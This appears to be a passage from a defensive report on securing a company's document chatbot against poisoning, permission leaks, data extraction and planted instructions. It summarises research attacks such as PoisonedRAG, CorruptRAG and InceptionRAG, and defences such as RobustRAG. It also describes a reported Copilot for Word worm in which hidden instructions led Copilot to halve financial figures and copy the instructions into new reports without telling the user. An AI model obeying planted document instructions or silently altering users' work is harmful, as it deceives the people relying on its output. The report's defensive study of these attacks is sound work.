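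Few researchers have worked on provenance. Of the 64 attack papers, 42 start with poisoning, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers mainly protect the document collection. Two of these, *RAG-Forensics* and *Who Taught the Lie?*, trace a bad answer back to the passages that caused it, after the damage is done. *D-RAG* spreads control of provenance and access across several parties, and *Proof-Carrying Answers* links answers to their evidence with cryptographic records. Such records can establish where a page came from, but not whether its contents, such as an account number, are correct.

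The count covers research papers up to April 2026 and does not measure how many organisations already restrict what they index. It does mean that the case for document owners, expiry dates and review queues rests mostly on ordinary records management and on audits such as the one of Ask Astro, with little experimental evidence of how much each measure helps.

### Why an internal document may not be trustworthy

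A trust level based on where a file was saved can be wrong, because software now writes many internal documents from other documents. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) demonstrates the consequences in Microsoft's Copilot for Word, which drafts and edits documents from source files.

His attack began with a market analysis from outside the organisation, which contained instructions in white type on a white background. According to The Hacker News, Word removed colour and font size before sending the text to the model, so the model received instructions that the employee couldn't see. When asked to draft a quarterly report, Copilot halved every financial figure and copied the instructions into the new report in white, eight-point type. It didn't mention either change.

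Måløy then removed the original file and used the first-quarter report as a source for the second-quarter one. Copilot halved the figures again and passed the instructions on to the new report. The document carrying the instructions was now an ordinary internal report written by a colleague, and nothing in it showed that they came from the market analysis.

Copilot could use the malicious file even if the employee did not attach it. In one test it searched the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, for a quarterly report, found the malicious market analysis in a different folder from the other sources, and used it. The instructions spread only when someone starts a new draft or edit with an infected file among the sources. Måløy reported no attacks outside his tests, and he withheld the exact wording of the instructions.

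Microsoft tried to fix the problem twice. Måløy reported it on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. A new editing feature went live on 3 April and blocked his original wording. On 9 April he verified the block but got the attack to work again with a different prompt, and Microsoft opened another case. On 14 July Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. The next day he reproduced the whole chain, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6. The attack still worked in modified form when he published on 28 July, 144 days after his report.

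Microsoft gave a more favourable account in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, saying that it had "addressed the findings" and uses safeguards at several points. Both accounts can be true if Microsoft blocked the prompts it received but other wordings still work.

Måløy does not expect a better detector to solve the problem. A model has to read a text to judge whether it is malicious, so "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection". He argues in iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* that putting a separate detector in front only moves the problem, because the detector would need to be about as capable as the model it protects. This is a strong argument against relying on a model's judgement, but it applies much less to comparing parser output with the visible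 page, which looks for hidden text and does not require understanding it.

In the company's index, a document made from other documents should get the lowest trust level among its sources. If an employee has an assistant write a wiki page from a supplier's PDF, the page keeps the supplier's trust level until a person has reviewed it. The indexing program can apply this rule only if the document's sources are recorded. Måløy proposed that generated documents carry a record of their source material and the model's edits, which would help people trace an injection but would not prevent one.

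Without such records, the company could put every assistant-written page in the review queue. If that added 40 pages a day (an invented figure), the reviewers would have 60 to read instead of 20, which would take three hours instead of one. To shorten the queue, the company could run the automatic comparison on all of these pages and have people read only those that mention payments, amounts or deadlines. The comparison would have found the white text in the infected reports but not the halved figures, which were in plain sight. Only someone who checked those figures against the accounts would have noticed they were wrong.

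## Limiting retrieval to what each employee may read

A salary review can be accurate, current and free of hidden text and still be off limits to a contractor. The company therefore needs a second control that limits the chatbot to passages the person asking may read.

### Copied text without its permissions

The indexing program has to read every document on the allow-list, so the company gives it an account with broad rights. The program copies the text into the index, but it doesn't copy the permissions from the HR system or the wiki unless somebody programs it to. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI systems, warns that similarity search can bring up sensitive text that an application's ordinary permissions would hide.

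Telling the model in the prompt not to discuss salaries with contractors doesn't solve this, because the salaries are already in the context and keeping them out of the answer depends on how the model interprets the instruction. A contractor who asks whether a colleague earns more than 50,000 might get a "yes", which reveals salary information without quoting the figure. If the model has only text to go on, it also can't verify who is asking, so a contractor can claim to work in HR.

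More training doesn't make the model an access control either. *Permit* (2026) points out that alignment, the general training of models towards safe behaviour, can make a model apply the same caution to users with different permissions. Such a model might refuse to answer the salary question for an HR manager as well as for a contractor.

*ARBITER* (2025) describes using a separate language model to control access. The model checks requests and answers against the asker's role, using a few examples instead of a specially trained classifier. It reached 85% accuracy on invented roles, which its developers consider too low for a company to deploy. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for RAG, cites a test of confidentiality filters by Byun and colleagues (2025). The filters' recall, the share of confidential cases they caught, fell to 74.35% when questions left out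 the project's name, as employees' questions often do.

Fixed permission rules in the database look much better. The same survey reports that Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) used row-level security, in which the database itself withholds records that a user may not read. Leakage between customers sharing one system fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. If the 0.2% means two leaks in 1,000 queries, the zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system that still leaked at the old rate would pass the same test about one time in seven:

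$$(1-0.002)^{1000}\approx 0.135$$

The stronger argument for such rules is that their result doesn't depend on how the employee words the question.

### Filtering before or after the search

To filter before the search, the indexing program stores with each passage the groups that may read the original document. When an employee asks a question, the software gets the employee's groups from the login system, never from the chat. If *R(p)* is the set of groups that may read passage *p*, and *G(u)* the set of groups that employee *u* belongs to, the search ranks only the passages where the two sets overlap:

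$$\{\,p : R(p)\cap G(u)\neq\varnothing\,\}$$

Filtering afterwards means that the search ranks the whole index and the software then drops whatever the employee may not read. Suppose a contractor may read 30% of the index and the search returns ten passages. If the results are a random mix, about three remain:

$$10\times 0.30=3$$

On the same assumption, no passages remain for about 3% of questions (0.7 to the power of ten). Real results are not a random mix, however. A question about pay retrieves mostly HR files, so the contractor could easily lose all ten passages while the handbook's page on pay dates, which anyone may read, ranks eleventh. Fetching 33 passages would leave about ten on average, but a question about pay might require fetching hundreds.

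*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates filtering after retrieval as the easiest method to build but the least secure, because the index has already returned the forbidden text and only a single filter keeps it from reaching the model. The company would also have to check where else the text went before it was filtered, such as the re-ranking model or a debugging log.

Separate indexes for each group give the strongest isolation, but their number can grow quickly. A document shared by several groups needs either a copy in each group's index or a separate index for that combination of groups, and ten groups can form 1,023 combinations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a claims officer who may open only the claims in her own queue. The example combines a filter before the search, a second check after it, and separate storage for the most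 restricted documents. The invented company could do the same and keep salary reviews in an index that only HR's chatbot can reach. It could also leave them out of every index, which is simpler if HR doesn't need the chatbot to search them.

Mu and colleagues also recommend checking permissions again before retrieved text reaches the model, and filtering out single items within a page where necessary. They caution that permissions don't protect against an instruction planted in a document that the user is allowed to read.

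### Late changes, shared answers and mixed summaries

The index stores copies of the permissions, which go out of date when the originals change. Suppose HR closes a project folder to contractors at nine in the morning and the index updates its permissions at two the next morning. For those 17 hours, contractors can still get answers drawn from the folder. Large changes take longer because the index must update each passage separately. A hypothetical folder of 500 documents with 20 passages each would need 10,000 updates.

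Storing the names of groups instead of people avoids some of this work. When a contractor leaves a project, the index doesn't have to change, because the software looks up the contractor's groups with each question. To catch changes to the documents' own permissions, the software can check in the source system whether the employee may still open the documents behind the final ten passages, which takes at most ten lookups. If the source system doesn't respond, the chatbot should leave the passages out.

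This last check also catches some wrong labels. According to *Protection Is Not One Event*, Thornton (2026) found that defences for retrieval that combines ordinary search with a graph of linked facts remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the documents' labels were randomly wrong.

A chatbot may save time and money by caching its answers and reusing them for similar questions, but this can bypass every permission filter. If an HR manager asks which teams the reorganisation will affect and a contractor later asks the same thing, the software returns the stored answer without running a search, so it never checks the contractor's permissions. The company can prevent this by storing a list of each answer's sources and reusing the answer only for people who may read all of them. The chatbot will reuse fewer answers, but the most common questions, such as those about expenses, draw on documents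 that everybody may read.

A summary should also be limited at first to people who may read all of its sources. If 12 people may read the HR plan, 40 may read the engineering budget and three may read both, only those three should be able to read a summary of the two. Without this limit, a manager who saves the summary on the wiki gives it to all 2,000 employees. Someone with authority over both documents can open the summary to more people after reading it. Some indexing programs can create the same problem before anyone asks a question, because they write a summary of each folder to improve search.

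To investigate a leak, the company needs a record of each access decision. *AGL-1* lists the minimum: the query, the identity of the asker, whether the system allowed or refused access and why, and the identifiers and versions of the sources. The log will contain sensitive questions, so it needs restricted access too.

### Files that were always open to too many people

All of these checks assume the original permissions are correct. Suppose someone in HR saved a restructuring plan three years ago with a link that anyone in the company could open. Nobody opened it because nobody knew it was there. An employee now asks for help with next year's goals, the search finds the plan, and every permission check passes.

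In a TikTok sketch by Kyler Cheatham with much the same plot, an employee asks Microsoft's Copilot to prepare her performance goals and learns that her job may end in February. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) explains that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but security experts worry about how much that includes. People Matters, relaying the same Fortune report, attributes overly broad access to old sharing settings, public links and overly large groups.

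There is little evidence on how often chatbots reveal restricted information to employees. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security firm Zenity, told Fortune that his firm had seen "many cases" of AI agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access, but the account in People Matters gives no count. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data. That figure reflects concern about leaks rather than how often they occur, and the survey's sponsor, CoreView, is a vendor with an interest in the subject.

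Even so, Bargury's explanation of the problem is convincing. He argues that companies relied on documents being hard to find, because a curious person would give up after enough fruitless searching, whereas software can keep going. A documentation chatbot is designed to make documents easy to find.

His remedy is more debatable. He compares keeping sensitive files away from AI agents to a game of "Whac-a-Mole" and would rather detect misuse and react quickly. That makes sense for agents that search across a user's computer. But a documentation chatbot searches only what the company has indexed, so excluding sensitive files works much better there. Detection also comes too late if an employee has already read about her own redundancy.

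Before launch, the company can list every allow-listed file that all staff can open and have the owners confirm that this is intended. It can also search from an ordinary employee's account for words such as "redundancy", "salary" and "password". As a stopgap, Microsoft's customers can use Restricted Content Discovery, a setting that hides chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot. It doesn't correct the permissions, so anyone with the link to a file on those sites can still open it.

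### Copilot and the confidential emails

Companies often add sensitivity labels as a second layer of protection. An employee marks an email "Confidential", and a data loss prevention (DLP) rule is supposed to stop Copilot from processing anything with that label, but this protection failed in early 2026.

In customer notice CW1226324 of 3 February, Microsoft said a "code issue" had let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders seem to have been unaffected. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that sent messages presumably included whole threads, including other people's replies.

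Customers had reported the fault on 21 January. According to Microsoft's alerts, cited in The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, the company began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem, but on 19 February it was still waiting for the fix to reach every affected system. In its first alert, Microsoft said only that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages", which may be why the fault went largely unnoticed for two weeks.

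Microsoft told The Stack that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is plausible, since the emails were in the user's own mailbox. Its claim that its data protection policies "remained intact" is harder to accept, because the software wasn't enforcing the customers' rule. Microsoft did not answer when The Stack asked whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations. The known facts point to a labelling failure, not to one employee reading another's mail.

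Even when the rule worked, it covered less than its name implied. Microsoft announced in 2025 that it would apply only to emails sent on or after 1 January 2025, so companies needed another way to protect older confidential emails. Microsoft also said the preview version would have no alerts or audit records.

Office365ITPros showed how to test such a rule. Its author sent himself a labelled message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. The fix had arrived by then, and Copilot withheld the content. The invented company could plant a harmless labelled document in every kind of folder it indexes, including Sent Items, and ask about each one after every software update.

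### What people can extract from an index they may search

Even perfect permissions don't stop an employee from using the chatbot to copy the documents it draws on. If the employee could already open every document, the chatbot mostly makes copying faster, which matters when someone is about to join a competitor or a thief has an employee's password. The risk is greater where the company lets people ask about documents they aren't allowed to open. For example, contractors might get answers based on closed tickets but have no access to the helpdesk system.

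Zeng and colleagues studied this early on in *The Good and The Bad* (2024). Xu and colleagues summarise the work as showing that retrieval opened a new way for the document collection to leak, but could also reduce some leaks of text the model had memorised in training. Since then, 16 of the 64 attack studies in their survey have mainly targeted private knowledge.

Bulk extraction recovers as much of an index as possible by asking many questions. In *Spill the Beans*, the attacker gets the model to repeat the passages it has received. A filter that compares answers with the stored text could catch much of the repeated text. *IKEA* is harder to detect because it collects the knowledge through ordinary-looking questions, without asking the model to break a rule. *RAGCRAWLER* chooses each new question by following connections in the material it has already recovered.

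The newer benchmark KE-Bench tests four extraction methods, including *IKEA*, against different search models, language models and datasets under common conditions. It is the only one of the 15 evaluation studies in the survey that centres on attackers who don't know in advance what they will find. Results from other studies are hard to compare because some count exactly copied text, some count personal details, and others score how well an attacker guesses what is in the index. A company testing its own chatbot should record what fraction of the index the tester recovered and how many questions it took.

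A membership inference attack tests whether a particular document is in the index. One method is to ask questions that the chatbot could answer only if it had the document, and another is to compare the suspected text with what the chatbot generates. Just learning that a file called "Closure of the northern office" exists would tell the people who work there something they didn't know. In the Project Bunny test, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. That was harmless because the man was asking about his own email, but the same reply would confirm to anybody else that the project exists. The chatbot should give the same reply for a forbidden document as for one that doesn't exist. Filtering before the search achieves this almost automatically.

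*S-RAG* uses the same test, membership inference, to let people check whether a company has put their personal data into an index.

Embedding inversion reconstructs text from stolen embeddings. Palanisamy and colleagues list embeddings among the places where sensitive information can leak. A thief who can run the same embedding model can embed guesses at the text and see which is closest to the stolen embedding, or train another model to generate the text directly. A thief who copies the whole index doesn't need inversion, because the passages are stored next to their embeddings. Inversion matters when the company keeps the text in-house and sends only the embeddings to an outside search service. The company should protect the embeddings as carefully as the documents.

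### What rate limits, redaction and differential privacy cost

Rate limits slow down bulk extraction. Suppose an index has 10,000 passages and each answer reveals five at random. Because of repeats, a thief would need about 4,600 questions to see 90% of the index:

$$\frac{10{,}000}{5}\times\ln 10\approx 4{,}605$$

At one question per second this takes 77 minutes, but with a limit of 50 questions a day it takes about three months. An attacker who avoids repeats needs only 2,000 questions, which takes 40 days under the same limit. These numbers are illustrative, but few employees would ask 50 questions a day, so the limit would inconvenience few of them. The limit doesn't protect a secret that fits into one answer, and a group of colleagues can get around it by dividing the questions among themselves.

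Redaction removes names, account numbers and similar details before the model or the employee sees them. It suits the closed tickets, because nobody needs the name and phone number of the person whose receipt failed to upload. For supplier payments, it would delete the number the employee wants. Redaction can also leave enough clues for someone to identify a person by combining several answers. *SEAL-Tag* tries to prevent this by tracking what a series of questions has revealed.

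Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. In its strictest form here, the chatbot must answer almost as it would if any single document were missing. For two indexes *D* and *D′* that differ by one document, and any answer *a*, the system *M* must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D)=a]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')=a]$$

A smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose the chatbot would guess "30 days" 10% of the time if the expense policy were missing. With ε = 1, it may give that answer at most 27% of the time when the policy is there, since *e* is about 2.7. This intended limit on one document's influence defeats the chatbot's purpose, which is to repeat what a single authoritative document contains. A larger ε permits better answers but protects less, and each further question weakens the privacy guarantee.

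Some methods reduce the drawbacks by applying the guarantee only to particular words or names. *DP-SynRAG* instead uses a fixed privacy budget to generate an artificial document collection once, and later questions use no more of that budget. This could work for finding common faults across thousands of support tickets, where no single ticket matters much. The company has no reason to accept the drawbacks for the policy handbook, which every employee may read in full.

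## Keeping false passages from deciding the answer

Permission checks won't stop the fraudster's forged wiki page, because every employee is allowed to read it. If the page gets through the review queue, the search can return it alongside genuine documents, and the model must write one answer from passages that disagree. That answer depends on how many passages are false, what they claim and how the chatbot combines them.

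### Getting a false passage retrieved and repeated

Much of the later research builds on the experiments in *PoisonedRAG* (USENIX Security 2025). The attacker chooses a question and a false answer in advance and can add a few passages to the index, but cannot read the other documents or query the chatbot's language model. In the version described here, the attacker doesn't know the embedding model either. The fraudster is in much the same position once he can write to the wiki using an employee's stolen password.

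The researchers took 100 questions from Natural Questions and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They then added five false passages per question to an index of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. The chatbot retrieved five passages for each question and answered with PaLM 2, a Google model of the time. It gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one page, and 91% on MS-MARCO, a set built from web documents. A large index offered little protection, since the attack still succeeded 95% of the time among 21 million passages.

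The researchers also tested separately the two conditions for poisoning, that the search returns the text and that the model adopts its claim. These are the results on Natural Questions:

| Planted text | Share of the five places it filled | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles the question but makes no claim | 100% | 3% |
| Makes the false claim but isn't matched to the question | 48% | 69% |
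| Does both | 96% | 97% |

On HotpotQA, the unmatched false claims succeeded every time, so a fraudster who writes a clear page about the supplier's new account may need no special technique.

The 97% figure comes from a test in which almost all of the five passages given to the chatbot were false. A person answering from the same passages would probably do no better. The attack succeeded less often when the chatbot retrieved more passages than the attacker had planted, but with 50 passages, about 10% of them planted, it still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. Most of the other 45 passages probably didn't contain the answer and so didn't contradict the false claim.

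Ordinary testing would probably miss such an attack. When the researchers asked 1,000 questions they hadn't targeted, the planted passages turned up for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. A company that tests its chatbot only on expenses and holidays wouldn't find out whether it answers correctly about the supplier's account.

Several simple defences did little. Rewording each question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. Removing exact duplicates changed nothing because the planted passages all differed. Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, can catch garbled writing, but GPT-4 had written the false claims in fluent English. Any threshold that caught most of them also flagged a large share of the clean texts. Two more elaborate designs, Self-RAG and CRAG, assess retrieved passages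 before relying on them, but still gave the attacker's answer to more than three quarters of the questions. They mainly check whether a passage is relevant, and the planted passages were relevant.

### When one passage is enough

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one passage per question, because something like five new pages about one supplier's bank details might make a reviewer suspicious. In its attack, CorruptRAG, the passage describes the true answer as outdated and presents the false one as its replacement. Both versions of the attack outperformed earlier ones on several datasets. This wording is hard to filter because honest documents often use it too. The company's real expense policy, for example, might well include a note that the 90-day limit no longer applies.

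In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) turned the same idea into a short narrative. The planted document acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and claims that several authorities now support the new one. With one planted document per question, the attack succeeded 61% to 91% of the time across three question sets and four language models. For every combination of question set and model, it matched the best competing attack or beat it by up to 11 percentage points.

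These figures need some caution because Lu and colleagues tested only small language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and tested no defences. By default, the model that wrote the false documents also judged whether the attack had succeeded. The indexes were also tiny. The one for the 100 Natural Questions items held only 115 to 127 clean passages, so the 86% to 91% success there is a poor guide to a chatbot that searches millions of passages. It may be a better guide to internal documentation, because each question had little more than one genuine passage to support the true answer, and a company's expense limit may likewise appear on just one current page.

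An attacker can also split a false claim between passages. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted two passages that look harmless separately but together lead to a false conclusion. In the company, one page could give a holding company's account number and another could state that the holding company now collects the supplier's payments. Neither page links the supplier's name to the account number, but a model that reads both can make the connection.

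The split attack defeats filters that look for one suspicious passage. Against a filter that examines how strongly the model attends to each passage, it succeeded 72.3% of the time on Natural Questions, while earlier poisoning attacks reached at most 16.7%. Zhang and colleagues also compared models of 7 billion to 1,000 billion parameters and found the larger ones more vulnerable. They attribute this to stronger reasoning, which seems likely because the model has to infer the false conclusion. A company can't count on upgrading its model to solve the problem.

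### Slanted opinions and useless answers

Some attackers want to influence every answer on a subject. Xu and colleagues list *Topic-FlipRAG* and *FlippedRAG* among the attacks that change the stance a chatbot takes. Other attacks in their survey target questions that the attacker hasn't seen. *GASLITE* makes planted text rank highly for such questions about a chosen concept, and *UniC-RAG* groups many target questions and generates a small set of texts to cover them.

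Suppose a competitor wants employees to distrust one of the company's suppliers. A few pages that dwell on late deliveries could influence answers about the supplier's prices, its reliability and whether to renew its contract. Each page might be accurate and mislead only by what it leaves out, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. Only 2 of the 56 defence studies in the survey deal with attacks on open-ended targets. A simple precaution is to count how often each passage appears in answers about a topic. If a page added last week appears in, say, 80% of the answers about one supplier, somebody should read it and find out who wrote it.

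*ConfusedPilot* is closer to the company's situation. In Xu and colleagues' summary, the planted document contains instructions suited to an enterprise assistant. For example, a forged page might claim to be the only valid source on supplier payments. This false claim also works as an instruction to disregard the finance department's page, so a filter for false facts and a filter for instructions could each miss it.

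An attacker may also want to stop the chatbot from answering. Shafran and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single "blocker" document can make it refuse a question. Employees would at least notice the refusals and complain.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, studied a failure that is harder to spot, which they call a "soft failure". Their planted documents make the chatbot write fluent answers that never commit to anything. Asked about the expense deadline, the company's chatbot might discuss the purpose of deadlines and mention differing interpretations, but never give a number. Developers deliberately train models to hedge when sources seem uncertain, and the attack exploits this.

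The attacker adds one document per question and improves it by watching the chatbot's answers. Zhang and colleagues used 100 questions from each of three sets, including one on financial advice, all of which the chatbot answered properly without the attack. The documents produced soft failures more than 79% of the time and refusals less than 15% of the time. Most of the experiments used Llama 2 and Mistral models, which are now old, but the same documents also worked unchanged against commercial models.

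Employees are likely to blame such answers on gaps in the documentation, which delays any investigation. Counting refusals wouldn't reveal the problem either, but when a question needs a number or a date, the software can check whether the answer contains one. If answers to the expense question suddenly stop including a number of days, the cause is probably a recent change to the index.

### Answering from each passage separately

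RobustRAG, by Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, keeps the passages apart, so that a false one can't change how the model reads the others. It works in three steps:

1. The software divides the retrieved passages into groups, by default with one passage in each.
2. The model answers the question once for each group without seeing the others. If the group contains no relevant information, the model replies that it doesn't know.
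3. The software combines the separate answers by a fixed rule.

For multiple-choice questions, the rule is a majority vote. Open questions are harder because "30 days" and "within a month" mean about the same but don't match as text. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer, so repeating "90 days" fifty times on one page adds only one to its count. It then discards the rare keywords, and the model writes the final answer from the rest without seeing the passages again.

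The other version combines the answers while the model is writing them. For each next token, the model produces one list of probabilities per passage, and the software adds the lists. No probability can exceed 1, so one passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the two highest totals are too close, the software can use the token that the model would choose without any documents. This version keeps more detail in longer answers but, unlike the keyword version, needs access to the model's token probabilities.

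Suppose the chatbot retrieves five passages about expenses. Four say 30 days and one, the old wiki page, says 90. An attacker now alters some of the passages that say 30:

| Passages altered | Votes for 30 days | Votes for 90 days | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 30 days |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 30 days |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 90 days |

Each altered passage takes a vote from the true answer and gives it to the false one, so the lead shrinks by two. If the winner has *v*₁ votes and the runner-up *v*₂, an attacker who alters *m* passages cannot change the result as long as

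$$v_1-v_2>2m$$

Here the lead is three, which is enough for one altered passage but not for two.

When an attacker can only add passages, each new one that enters the top five pushes out the lowest-ranked passage. Xiang and colleagues therefore count only the honest passages that are sure to remain and require a lead greater than *m* among them. With two added passages, the top three honest ones remain. If the old wiki page ranks first, as it did in the similarity example, those three split two to one for 30 days, and the attacker's two votes make it three to two for 90 days. If the old page ranks fourth or fifth, the remaining three all give 30 days, and the true answer wins three to two.

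### How strong the guarantee is

This kind of reasoning lets Xiang and colleagues *certify* a result, which means showing that no attack within the stated limit can change a correct answer to a wrong one, even if the attacker knows the whole system. Testing a defence against known attacks can't provide this assurance, because someone may invent a better attack.

The keyword version needs a longer calculation. Some keywords are so common in the answers from genuine passages that they will always be kept, and others are so rare that the attacker can't get them included. For the keywords in between, a program tries every combination, has the model answer from each, and records the worst result. If there are too many combinations to try, the question counts as unprotected.

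The main tests used 10 passages from Google Search, one of them controlled by the attacker. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which nothing in the attacker's passage could have produced a wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions, it was 71% with Mistral 7B and 69% with Llama 2 7B. It was 31% to 38% on open questions about recent news from RealtimeQA, and 26% to 36% on Natural Questions.

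Mistral's results on the open RealtimeQA questions show how certified accuracy differs from accuracy under the attacks tested. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| System | No attack | Planted instruction | Planted falsehood | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 69 | 5 | 16 | None |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71 | 72 | 72 | 38 |
| RobustRAG, token by token | 62 | 57 | 56 | 37 |

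Under both attacks, the keyword version did about as well as with no attack, although it could guarantee only 38% of its answers. The other correct answers survived these two attacks but might not survive a stronger one. Each set contained only 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

The certificate applies to a test set with known answers and clean passages, but the company can still use the voting rule on live questions. If eight of ten passages say 30 days and one says 90, the lead is seven. Even if three of those passages were planted, replacing them with clean ones would reduce the lead by at most six, so 30 days would still win. This shows that three or fewer planted passages didn't decide the answer, though 30 days could still be wrong.

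RobustRAG increases response time by less than it increases the number of model calls. With ten passages, the model answers ten times but reads only one passage each time. Response times were 1.16 to 3.65 times those of an ordinary chatbot. In the slowest case, an answer took 1.68 seconds instead of 0.46. A company that pays per token would also pay to send the operator's instructions ten times.

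Larger groups can restore some lost accuracy. Without an attack, the token-by-token version had a seven-point drop in accuracy, which putting three passages in each group removed. This also weakened the guarantee, because fewer groups were left to outvote a bad one.

Separating the passages also works against falsehoods split across pages. If the model never reads the page about the holding company together with the page that gives its account number, it can't combine them. Zhang and colleagues propose a defence of this kind, called HODOR, in *InceptionRAG*. But correct answers sometimes need two pages as well. For example, an employee's hotel allowance for a trip could depend on both the travel policy and a separate list of expensive cities. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking such questions into simpler ones and running the defence on each, but they leave this for future work.

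### When only one page has the answer

Voting works only when accurate passages that contain the answer outnumber the false ones. Xiang and colleagues point out that otherwise even a person couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone. Their test questions suited the method because many websites report the same news. A company usually tries to keep each rule in one place, since copies go out of date, so a vote over its documentation has very few accurate passages to count.

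Suppose the old 90-day page is gone and only the current policy gives the expense limit. The search still returns five passages, but four are about other topics, such as receipts and travel bookings, and for each of those the model replies that it doesn't know.

| Planted pages saying 90 days | Votes for 30 days | Votes for 90 days | No answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 30 days |
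| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Tie |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 90 days |

One planted page is enough to create a tie. Retrieving 50 passages instead of 5 wouldn't help, because the extra 45 wouldn't mention the deadline.

The keyword version is also weak when few passages produce an answer. In the tests on short answers, Xiang and colleagues kept a keyword if its count reached a fifth of the number of answers, or three, whichever was lower. With two answers, the threshold is 0.4, so "30 days" and "90 days" both remain. With five answers, it is one, so both remain even if the vote is four to one. The model then chooses between them without being given the counts. A planted keyword that appears once is removed only if at least six passages produce an answer. A company with short lists of relevant passages should raise the threshold, although this will not break a tie.

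The majority of passages can also be wrong without an attacker. If three teams copied the old 90-day limit into their own wiki pages, those pages outvote the current policy three to one, even though all three repeat the same outdated page. Long documents cause a similar problem because the indexing program may cut a planted page into four passages that all mention the false deadline, which gives one page four votes.

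To reduce this effect, the software can count documents instead of passages and give all pages written by one account a single shared vote. The fraudster would then need several accounts. This is worth doing, but it doesn't help the lone policy page, which still has only one vote.

### Letting the source decide

To break the tie, the chatbot needs information about where each passage came from. Xiang and colleagues ignore rankings and timestamps because attackers on the web can manipulate both. A company can do better by using the trust level stored with each passage, which the fraudster can't raise by anything he writes on the page.

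The software should apply the trust level, not the model, because a model that has to judge a source by its text can be misled by false signs of authority. *InceptionRAG* adds phrases that make its planted passages seem authoritative, and *ToxicRAG* cites supposed authorities for the same purpose.

One option is to give each source a weight. If a handbook page counts for five votes and a wiki page for one, a single handbook page outvotes one forged wiki page, but five forged pages tie with it and six outvote it. The company could also limit the whole wiki to four votes, so that a single handbook page would always outvote it, however many wiki pages agree.

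That limit amounts to a simpler rule, which is to check sources in order of trust and stop at the first one that answers the question. The company could use weights for troubleshooting a build server, where six engineers may know more than an old manual, and the stricter rule for expenses and payments, where the threat model already allows only the handbook and the finance records.

Neither rule works if planted pages crowd the authoritative one out of the context. The software can prevent this by searching the handbook separately and reserving places for its results, for example four out of ten. Even then, a badly cut handbook passage may omit the deadline. The model would reply that it doesn't know, and the software would then search the wiki, which contains the forged page. For payment questions, it is therefore safer to use only the finance records and have the chatbot give no account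 if they don't contain it.

A chatbot that relies on the most trusted source will repeat the wrong expense limit if HR forgets to update the handbook or someone uses an editor's stolen password to change it, even if many other pages contradict it. A majority vote might have given the right answer. This risk is the main argument against ranking sources strictly, and it is serious for any document that people rarely check. It seems acceptable for the expense policy because a second editor has to approve changes and an owner confirms the page every year.

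The company can also use the disagreement to find errors. When the handbook gives 30 days and a wiki page gives 90, the chatbot answers from the handbook and the software sends both passages to the handbook's owner. The owner can then correct whichever page is wrong, or report the wiki page if nobody recognises it.

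## Keeping instructions in retrieved documents from being obeyed

Ranking sources by trust can make the chatbot favor the handbook over a forged wiki page, but a planted instruction can work without outranking other sources. Suppose someone on the purchasing team selects "supplier documents" and asks about a delivery. The search returns five passages, one of which tells the model to give a fraudster's account number for all payments. The model may obey that instruction even if the other four passages are accurate. Removing hidden text before indexing doesn't help if the instruction is visible. The builder can warn the model about planted instructions, mark the retrieved text, choose a model trained to ignore instructions in documents, or screen the passages before the model sees them.

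Two early studies measured how often such instructions work. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2023) built BIPIA, a benchmark that plants instructions in material such as emails, web pages and tables. More capable models tended to obey them more often on text tasks. *Rag and Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) tested complete RAG systems, in which the search had to return the planted document before the attack could work. Most attacks produced the attacker's answer about 40% of the time, or up to 60% counting responses that also gave the true answer. Changing the system's settings helped little, and the most protective combination made the chatbot work much worse. Neither study tested adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence.

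### Reminders and delimiters

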